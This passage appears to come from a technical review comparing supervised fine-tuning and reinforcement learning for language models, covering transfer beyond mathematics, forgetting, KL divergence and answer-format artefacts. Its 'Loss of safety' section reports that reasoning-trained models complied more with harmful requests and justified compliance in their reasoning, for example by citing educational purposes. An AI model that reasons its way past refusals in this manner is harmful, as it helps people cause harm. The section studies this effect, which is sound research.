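| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
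| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score. SFT with thinking came close to RL on AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, but its scores fell on programming and on all four non-reasoning tests. Its IFEval score fell by 27 points, while RL's rose slightly.

On the four other-reasoning tests, the average rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with thinking SFT and to 51.0% with RL. The paper reports 60.0% for RL, but its four scores average 51.0%. The reported indices for this group, 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL, don't match the scores either. The formula gives about 86 and 84, which would make the methods nearly equal. That similarity is almost entirely due to ACPBench, where all three trained copies scored at least six times as high as the base model. Without ACPBench, SFT's relative gain averages about zero and RL's averages 26%.

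Huan and colleagues also compared the methods on a broader dataset of 232,000 problems, which included subjects such as chemistry and business. They trained a model on it with SFT and compared this with General-Reasoner, an existing RL model built on the same base model. The SFT model was slightly better at mathematics, averaging 41.7% against General-Reasoner's 40.0%, but it scored only 31.7% on IFEval, where General-Reasoner scored 72.0%. So RL's lead outside mathematics doesn't depend on RL being better at mathematics.

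In the 14-billion-parameter runs, SFT and RL used the same problems and went through them about one and a half times. SFT had one example answer per problem, which came from a different model. RL sampled 16 answers each time it reached a problem, more than a million in total. The result therefore can't show whether the loss function, the number of answers or their source caused the difference.

### How far each method moved the model

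Huan and colleagues attribute SFT's losses to how much it changes the model. They measured changes inside the model with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They gave the model the same inputs before and after training, projected its internal activations at each layer onto the two main directions, averaged the results over the layers and measured how far the average had moved.

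On mathematics, this distance was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT with thinking. On the non-reasoning tests, it was nearly the same for both, at 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT, so it can't explain why RL averaged 53.2% and SFT only 21.1%. Alibaba's own fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, with thinking switched off, had moved much further, by 129.8, yet it beat the RL copy on all four tests.

The methods differ more clearly in measures of the models' output. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT without thinking. On MATH500, it was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT without thinking. Huan and colleagues also checked how the base model ranked each token that a trained copy had written. On average, the rank differed by about 1 place for the RL copy and 10.6 places for the copy trained by SFT without thinking.

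In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to begin by repeating the request, with nothing before it. The RL copy repeated the request and wrote an email. The SFT copy with thinking reasoned repetitively about the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. It had learned to think aloud before answering and did so even when the instructions ruled it out. Too little training may be the cause, since a model might learn to reason at length before it learns when to stop.

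### Longer supervised training

Ren and colleagues tested this with the same base model and a similar recipe. They had Qwen3-32B, in thinking mode, answer 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only the correct answers for training. One epoch, or pass through the data, produced much the same pattern as before. The AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. They then trained for eight epochs (640 updates). The table gives averages over three runs.

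| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

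Ren and colleagues call this pattern dip-and-recovery. Scores fall early in training, then recover and end above the base model's. Recovery is slower outside mathematics. After one epoch, MATH500 is up 13 points, while IFEval is 6 points below the base model. Someone who stopped training then would conclude that SFT on mathematics damages instruction following, but after eight epochs they would conclude that it improves it.

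During the dip, many answers probably never finished. After 20 updates, the average IFEval answer was 28,300 tokens long and the limit was 32,768, so most answers must have run to the limit or close to it. Ren and colleagues also counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "actually". Wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond contained 25.7 of them per 1,000 tokens after 40 updates and 9.9 after 640. The model seems to imitate the phrasing of careful reasoning first and learn how to reach a conclusion later.

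Repetition helped, which is some evidence against the view that SFT generalises badly because it memorises. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, a model that saw 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 61.7% on AIME24, while a model that saw 20,000 examples once scored 46.8% and 48.0%. The full recipe, with 20,000 examples seen eight times, did better than either, so variety helped as well.

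Ren and colleagues doubled the training to 16 epochs and found that scores held steady or kept improving as long as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrank during training. When the rate was constant, some scores outside mathematics fell towards the end. When they doubled that constant rate, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again. The early dip also appeared with a constant rate, so the shrinking rate does not cause it.

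Scores on reasoning tests also recovered in other models. SFT on mathematics raised GPQA-Diamond scores from 31.6% to 50.2% for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and from 20.9% to 41.4% for InternLM2.5-20B. Longer training did not restore instruction following in every model. IFEval scores ended 13 points below their starting value for Granite and 4 points below for InternLM.

### What the example answers contain

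The same loss function gave very different results with different example answers. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on each of four datasets of about 20,000 examples. The first contained the verified answers with long reasoning, and the second contained the same answers with the thinking removed, leaving short worked solutions. The third, from the NuminaMath collection, had the same problems with solutions written by people, which were often short and sometimes missing steps. The fourth replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, similar to the card game in Chu and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-32B wrote the long reasoning for both the first and fourth datasets.

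| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Verified long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Same answers, thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

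MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The base model's GPQA-Diamond score is 44.1% in this table and 41.8% in the study's other tables, so differences of two or three points on GPQA-Diamond mean little.

Training on NuminaMath lowered the model's scores on all five tests, including mathematics. Training on the version with the thinking removed raised all five scores, even though it used the same problems and also had short solutions. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the solutions. But the comparison doesn't separate quality from familiarity, because the better solutions came from a close relative of the model being trained, and the model could presumably match their style with smaller changes.

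Countdown involves no science and hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, but training on it raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 9 points and nearly tripled the AIME24 score. The model must have made better use of its existing knowledge by trying options, checking them and going back. SFT can therefore teach a procedure that carries over to other subjects, if the examples demonstrate it. The subject of the examples mattered less than one might expect, since the AIME24 score still reached 60.3% when Ren and colleagues used programming problems instead of mathematics.

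These gains come with longer answers that take more compute to generate, which accuracy figures don't measure. On GPQA-Diamond, the base model wrote about 1,000 tokens per answer, and the model trained on long reasoning wrote about 9,000.

### Stronger and weaker models

The benefit of training on long reasoning depends on the model. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same data with the same schedule, and the smaller the model, the less it gained. The smallest model's score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, but rose on some other tests, for example from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro.

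The smallest model never fully left the stage of very long answers. After 640 updates, it still wrote 28,200 tokens per GPQA-Diamond question. In one printed answer to a number problem, it listed the right candidates early, then proposed dozens of times to check the same three numbers until it ran out of space. Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the smallest and largest trained models gave to the tokens of 11 training answers. The largest model's advantage was greatest on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The smallest model had learned to continue a calculation but was worse at predicting when to change its line of reasoning.

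Size is only a rough guide to a model's strength. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but scored 53.7% on MATH500 before training, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3-14B. Training on the game Countdown raised InternLM2.5-20B's MATH500 score by less than a percentage point. If the game teaches a model how to use what it knows, a model that knows less mathematics has less to gain from it in mathematics.

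### Loss of safety

Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after SFT without the reasoning and 53.7% after SFT with it. Both training sets contained the same mathematics problems and final solutions, so the reasoning must account for most of the difference.

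The trained models often justified complying in their reasoning, for example by concluding that an answer would serve educational purposes. A keyword search found this kind of reasoning in 6.3% of the base model's answers, 31.0% after SFT without thinking and 67.3% after SFT with thinking. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens a general habit of finding ways round obstacles, including the model's own tendency to refuse, which would make the loss of safety a case of transfer from mathematics.

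A simpler possible explanation for the safety loss is that the model writes longer and more capable answers. The judge counts an attack as successful only if the answer fully carries out the request, and such answers will do this more often when the model complies. The study has no safety scores for RL, so it does not show whether RL on the same problems would have avoided the loss.

### Comparing equal amounts of data

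Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates as SFT. SFT was more accurate than the better of two versions of GRPO on all five reasoning tests, scoring 63.3% to 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 66.0% to 19.7% on AIME24. But Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% on AIME24 with GRPO from the same base model, so this was a weak RL run. Ren and colleagues warn against reading this result as a general advantage for SFT.

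Comparing the better run from each study is more informative, although their test set-ups differ. RL raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 15 points in Huan and colleagues' study, and eight epochs of SFT raised it by about 20 points in Ren and colleagues' study. The final IFEval scores were 70.0% with RL and 68.9% with SFT.

Hou and colleagues were more systematic about making the comparison fair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, sampling eight answers per problem. The model's average score on twelve general reasoning tests rose from 33.8% to 43.8%. They trained other copies with SFT, using one correct answer per problem. These copies were about as good at mathematics as the RL copy but worse on the general tests. Since RL had used eight times as many answers, they increased the SFT data step by step to match different quantities in the RL run.

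| Quantity matched to RL | Example answers | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | about 15,000 | Below RL |
| Problems that RL solved at least once | about 10,000 | Below RL, but better than with all problems |
| Correct answers | about 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All answers, right and wrong | about 138,000 | Level with RL |

Dropping the hardest problems helped even though it left less data. Most of the remaining gap closed when SFT used as many correct answers as RL. The last step added about 98,000 wrong answers, so about 70% of the answers in the dataset that matched RL were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. SFT made the model more likely to produce these wrong answers. If SFT still generalises as well as RL, learning what to avoid can't be essential for this kind of transfer.

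The source of the answers also affected how well SFT did on the general tests. With one answer per problem, SFT on answers from the RL copy did better than SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. SFT on a mixture with 70% of the answers from the RL copy did better still. With 138,000 answers, the best mixture was 90% from the RL copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and the model trained on it beat the RL copy on the general tests.

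### Rare solution methods as an explanation

A larger dataset might help because it shows the model more ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each example answer and found 138 methods. A few were very common and most were rare. Datasets with more answers per problem covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro, and more of the answers that used those methods were correct.

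This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Hou and colleagues counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset with eight times as many answers will cover more methods almost automatically. A stronger test would keep the number of answers fixed and remove the rare methods.

They also support the idea with a proof about a very small model, a single attention layer with a fixed output layer. Each question contains K clues, each leading to a different correct answer, and the model must learn to attend to the clues and ignore the filler around them. In the SFT data, one answer per question is common and the others are rare, so the SFT loss mainly teaches the model to attend to the clue for the common answer. The RL objective rewards the total probability of all correct answers, so it favours every clue equally.

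The test questions then contain only one of the clues. RL answers almost all of them correctly, with an error that shrinks like 1/K³. SFT does equally well on clues whose answers made up at least 1/log K of the training data for that question, but if that share was 1/K or less, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most 1/2. With K = 1,000, those thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%.

RL's success in the proof depends on its starting point. The small model initially attends to all clues equally, and its output layer already links each one to the right answer. A real model starts out much more likely to use some methods than others, and GRPO can reinforce only the methods that appear in its samples. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's outputs less varied, whereas RL in this proof gives every correct answer the same probability. The proof shows how rare examples can limit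 SFT, but it is weak evidence about whether RL avoids the same limit in practice.

### How much of the gap is answer format

Some of the lowest scores are hard to explain as a loss of ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that answered at random would get about 50%. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the SFT copy with thinking got 2.3%. It is more likely that the scoring program could not find a yes or a no in its answers than that the model had learned to be wrong almost every time. This is an inference, because the published scores don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

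Other results in the same study support this. Alibaba's fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 70.7% on HaluEval with thinking switched off and 5.5% with it switched on. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so it can't have lost the ability. On IFEval, switching thinking on lowered its score from 90.5% to 42.9%, almost exactly the level of the SFT copies. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model for one epoch, its HaluEval score rose to 76.0%. They allowed very long answers on all tests, and on IFEval they removed the thinking before checking the answer.

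The MC-TACO scores are suspicious for a different reason. The test asks whether a proposed answer is plausible, so only two replies are possible. Two SFT models in the audit scored exactly 33.9%, while the SFT copy without thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with thinking both scored exactly 66.1%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if two of the models always gave one reply and the other two always gave the opposite. If so, the base model scored 67.7%, hardly better than always giving the same reply, so it had little ability on this test for SFT without thinking to reduce.

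Part of SFT's loss still seems to be real. When Ren and colleagues removed the thinking before scoring IFEval, the model still lost 10 points after one epoch, much less than the 27 points that Huan and colleagues measured after one and a half epochs.

Answer format may also inflate the transfer credited to RL. Hou and colleagues report that RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 9.2% to 45.7%. However, random guessing among the test's ten options would get 10%, and Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model before fine-tuning, using a different set-up. Much of the gain could therefore come from giving answers that the scoring program can read. MMLU-Pro and two other tests with low starting scores, ACPBench and BBH, account for about four fifths of RL's total gain on the twelve general tests.

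MMLU-Pro also has a large effect on the comparison with SFT. The SFT copy trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. Hou and colleagues' main paper gives scores for five of the twelve general tests. RL leads this SFT copy by an average of 11.8 points across those five, but by only 3.6 points without MMLU-Pro. Its average lead over the SFT copy trained on the RL copy's own answers shrinks from 5.6 points to 0.4 when MMLU-Pro is excluded. If more data taught the SFT copies to answer MMLU-Pro in a readable form, that could explain part of the improvement that Hou and colleagues attribute to rare methods.

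An unreadable answer is still a failure for anyone using the model, but it differs from forgetting and is probably easier to fix. The Sokoban models that Lin and colleagues tested failed in a similar way, by answering with the old names for the moves.

### Who wrote the supervised data

The SFT runs that transferred well still relied on a checker or on RL. Huan et al. and Ren et al. kept only answers with the right result, so they used the same information that RL gets from its reward. Hou et al. included wrong answers in their largest dataset, but used the record of the RL run to decide how many right and wrong answers to include for each problem.

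RL-trained models also wrote some of the SFT data. In the mixture that beat RL, 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained copy, so the RL run had to come first. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main experiment with answers from DeepSeek-R1, an RL-trained model. By contrast, SFT on human-written solutions from NuminaMath made the model worse, although the solutions' uneven quality may be the reason.

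These experiments therefore test the loss function more than they test whether developers can do without RL. They are good evidence that imitation can teach reasoning that works in other subjects, once good examples exist. A developer with a stronger model to copy may get as much from SFT as from RL, but one whose model is already the strongest available needs another source of examples, such as RL.

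A cleaner test would use long, correct reasoning that no RL-trained model had written, for instance by having the base model write many answers and keeping the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* reports a comparison close to this, but it tested only mathematics.

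## Forgetting and how far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues attributed SFT's losses outside mathematics to how far it moves the model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made this idea precise enough to test in *RL's Razor*. They claim that, whichever fine-tuning method is used, forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the model before and after fine-tuning, measured on prompts from the new task. They also claim that RL forgets less than SFT because, of the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the starting model. Most experiments on forgetting start with a model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, rather than a base model.

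### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that has barely been trained forgets little, so a fair comparison of forgetting requires models that do equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and plotted each copy's score on the new task against its score on old ones. They then compared the best trade-offs between the two scores that each method reached.

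For language, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They measured its old abilities on six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For robotics, they trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

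RL improved the new skill while scores on the old tasks stayed almost constant. With SFT, scores on the old tasks fell as the new score rose, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. A larger model did not help, as SFT on the chemistry questions led to the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, GPT-4o for chemistry and a different robot model for the can task. So these results compare RL with imitating another model, which is only one form of SFT.

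### Two directions of KL divergence

The direction of the KL divergence can change which of two models counts as closer to a target. Forward KL averages log(target/model) over answers drawn from the target, and reverse KL averages log(model/target) over answers drawn from the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the target distribution has two peaks, with probability 0.495 on A, 0.01 on B and 0.495 on C. The table compares two models, neither of which matches this target.

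| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One peak | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the even spread, because the one-peaked model almost never outputs C, which the target outputs about half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the one-peaked model, because the even spread outputs B a third of the time and the target almost never does.

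Forward and reverse KL can also measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model, with the starting model as the target. Forward KL is large if the tuned model has nearly stopped giving answers it used to give. Reverse KL is large if the tuned model often gives answers the starting model almost never gave.

### What best predicts forgetting

Comparing many possible predictors of forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a tiny three-layer network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, using 500 images of each. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many output distributions were therefore equally accurate, as they are when a model writes solutions to a problem. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy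 on clothes.

RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. Across about 500 trained networks per method, forgetting plotted against forward KL on the digits followed the same curve for RL and both versions of SFT.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

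| Measure of change in the tiny network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the starting network | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, scaled by their effect on the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations (L2 distance) | 0.55 |
| Weights, summed absolute change | 0.34 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in the tiny network and 0.71 in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the tiny network, so the direction of the KL seems to matter little there.

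These are correlations, but Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the training labels. For each image, they took the starting network's output distribution, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This gives the fully accurate distribution closest to the starting network. SFT on labels drawn from it forgot less than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this setting, then, the choice of labels determined how much SFT forgot, and the SFT loss did not itself cause extra forgetting. The experiment is causal evidence that labels affect forgetting, but weaker evidence that KL is the mechanism, because labels closer to the starting network's distribution presumably also change the weights and activations less.

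### Why RL should stay close

Suppose a language model gives a right answer by a common method with probability 0.3, a right answer by a rare method with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale, the two methods have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of this distribution from the starting one is −log 0.4 = 0.92, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other fully accurate distribution is closer. If every SFT example uses the rare method, a model that fits them perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence from the starting distribution is log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

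The paper's theorem treats RL with right-or-wrong rewards as a repeated cycle. The model samples answers, the reward filters out the wrong ones, and training refits the model to the correct ones. Under certain conditions, this process ends at the distribution closest to the starting model's, out of all the fully accurate distributions the model can represent. The paper acknowledges that neural networks do not generally satisfy one of these conditions, which concerns the model's mathematical form.

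The theorem also assumes that each refit is exact or nearly so, whereas actual RL takes a small step on each batch. If the model stores one adjustable score per answer, small policy-gradient steps raise the probability of the common right answer by a larger factor than that of the rare one. In the example, RL would then end with a probability above 0.75 on the common method and a divergence between 0.92 and 1.20. That divergence is much smaller than 2.30, though RL would not reach the closest solution. The shift towards the common method also fits the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found after RLHF.

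The theorem uses reverse KL and the fit to forgetting uses forward KL, but at any given success rate both are smallest when the model keeps the same relative probabilities among its right answers and among its wrong ones. A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only the training prompts, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why larger shifts on those prompts disrupt old abilities.

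### On-policy sampling, negative examples and the KL penalty

Apart from the optional KL penalty, GRPO differs from ordinary SFT in using the model's own answers and in learning from wrong ones. Since Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL forgot little without a penalty, they tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task:

| Source of answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
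|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Another model | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is a simple form of RL that rewards right answers and ignores wrong ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones that other models wrote. The two methods that used the model's own answers had similar trade-offs, with smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than the two that used other models' answers. So the source of the answers mattered, and negative examples made little difference.

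In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each one on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. A larger Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. For the two larger models, the table gives the gain in accuracy on the trained task and the average drop on the others, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

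| Model and method | IFEval gain / drop | MMLU gain / drop | Countdown gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
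| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Plain REINFORCE has no baseline, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it also makes no update on wrong answers. Models trained with it forgot far less than those trained with SFT in most cases, although they sometimes learned much less too. The clearest comparison is Qwen trained on Countdown, where REINFORCE produced a slightly larger gain than SFT and no loss on other tasks, while SFT caused a 29-point loss on them.

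Some of SFT's losses are so complete that they may partly reflect a change in answer format, as in the mathematics experiments. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to exactly zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL on the same task.

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO without the KL penalty and found about the same trade-off, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

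### How fresh the answers must be

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written. After training this way on MMLU, the smallest Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. They then had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. For the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run forgot only slightly more than RL.

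*RL's Razor* does not easily explain the failure with the starting model's answers. Correct answers sampled from the starting model should cause the least forgetting, and they did in the tiny network. The likely difference is that Chen and colleagues had at most five answers per problem and trained on each twice. A model can lower its loss on a small fixed set by making those particular wordings very likely, which moves it away from the distribution they came from. The measured KL divergence was 39.3 for SFT on the model's own answers and 4.1 for GRPO, which supports this explanation. Drawing new samples during training prevents the problem because they reflect what the model currently writes.

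A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but SFT then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

### A simulation with two peaks

SFT minimises forward KL to the distribution that supplies its reference answers. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to the starting model's distribution, reweighted towards better-rewarded answers. The weaker the penalty, the closer this reweighted distribution comes to containing only the starting model's right answers. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show why RL might not abandon old behaviour for new, even though reverse KL can favour a single peak.

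Their target is a distribution on a number line, with a large peak near −3 for old knowledge and a small one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured the model's overlap with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is a single bell curve that starts on the old peak, it has to leave that peak to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL.

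The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one already near the old peak and the other at 0.5. Training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap because it took probability from the first curve to cover the new peak. Training with reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged.

This picture is useful, but it depends on the simulation's settings. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times as high for forward KL as for reverse KL, because at the lower rate forward KL never reached the new peak. When they placed the new peak further away, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. The simulation also makes old and new behaviour compete for the same total probability. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so changing how it answers arithmetic problems need not take probability from its replies in conversation.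 Forgetting across prompts must come from the parameters that the prompts share, which the simulation leaves out.

### Several tasks in a row

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. They measured forgetting as the average gap between a task's best accuracy during the sequence and its accuracy at the end. The gap was 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which they had not trained on, the model scored 47.5% before training, 30.6% after SFT and 48.3% after GRPO.

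SFT's learning rate was ten times that of RL, so the two methods were not perfectly matched. RL also did not always preserve general ability. Training with ReMax, another RL algorithm, lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 35.4%.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty lowered its average accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0% to 59.5%. However, training became unstable and needed several restarts, and the score on a test for hallucinated objects in images fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering. The penalty does not seem to be the main reason RL causes less forgetting, but it may protect some abilities.

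Lai and colleagues suggest that GRPO protects old abilities because it makes no update on problems the model cannot solve, whereas SFT still pushes the model towards the reference answer. When they tried to exploit this idea by removing the problems that the model could not yet solve, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. On their account the removal should have made little difference, so the result gives the idea little support. They present the explanation as empirical and unproven.

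In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies understate how much RL makes a model forget, because the test tasks are old and public, so the model may have seen them in pretraining and retain them easily. They chose five image tasks from 2025 that Qwen3-VL-4B initially did poorly on, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy measured just after training on each task and again after training on all five.

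| Method | Just after training | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |

RL caused a lot of forgetting here, but less than SFT. Among the three RL-trained models, the one trained with GSPO learned the most and also forgot the most, so part of GRPO's advantage may come from learning less. The penalty helped in this model, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes.

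### How far KL divergence explains forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting in their own experiments, so a linear fit would explain only about a quarter of the variation (r² = 0.27). GRPO had the smallest forward KL and the least forgetting, but the link was unreliable between the two forms of SFT and between tasks. For the smallest Qwen model, SFT on its own MMLU answers had a forward KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while GRPO on Countdown had a forward KL of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points.

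Shenfeld and colleagues compared models trained on the same task, where the relation between KL divergence and forgetting may be closer. The size of the Countdown figures also suggests that Chen and colleagues summed the divergence over whole answers, so longer answers would count for more. Even so, a developer cannot tell from a KL value how much a model has forgotten without other runs on the same task to compare it with.

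Luo and colleagues think the divergence should be measured on the old tasks. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

range of the reward × √(length limit × average KL per token / 2)

where the average runs over the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a reward from 0 to 1 and a divergence of only 0.0001 per token, the loss could still be as high as 0.22. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very small changes. The argument does explain why divergence on new prompts can be a poor guide, since it is informative only if the new and old tasks are similar enough.

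This is also relevant to GRPO's KL penalty, because the penalty applies only to prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues say that *RL's Razor* attributes RL's advantage to that penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty in that paper.

In the longer SFT runs by Ren and colleagues, the model's instruction following fell early in training and then recovered. If the model kept moving away from its starting point, as one would expect, distance alone can't explain the recovery. But the distance may have shrunk again as the answers became shorter.

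### On-policy training without a reward

Self-distillation is on-policy, like RL, because it trains on answers sampled from the model being trained, but it moves the model towards a different target. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the same model serves as teacher and student. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher receives the same prompt with an expert's demonstration added. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, without using a reward. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes related methods in which the teacher receives a known correct answer, or feedback such as an error message.

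How far the student moves depends on the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that the plain method treats the teacher's distribution at each token as the complete solution, rather than only as a direction to move in, and calls this choosing maximum plasticity.

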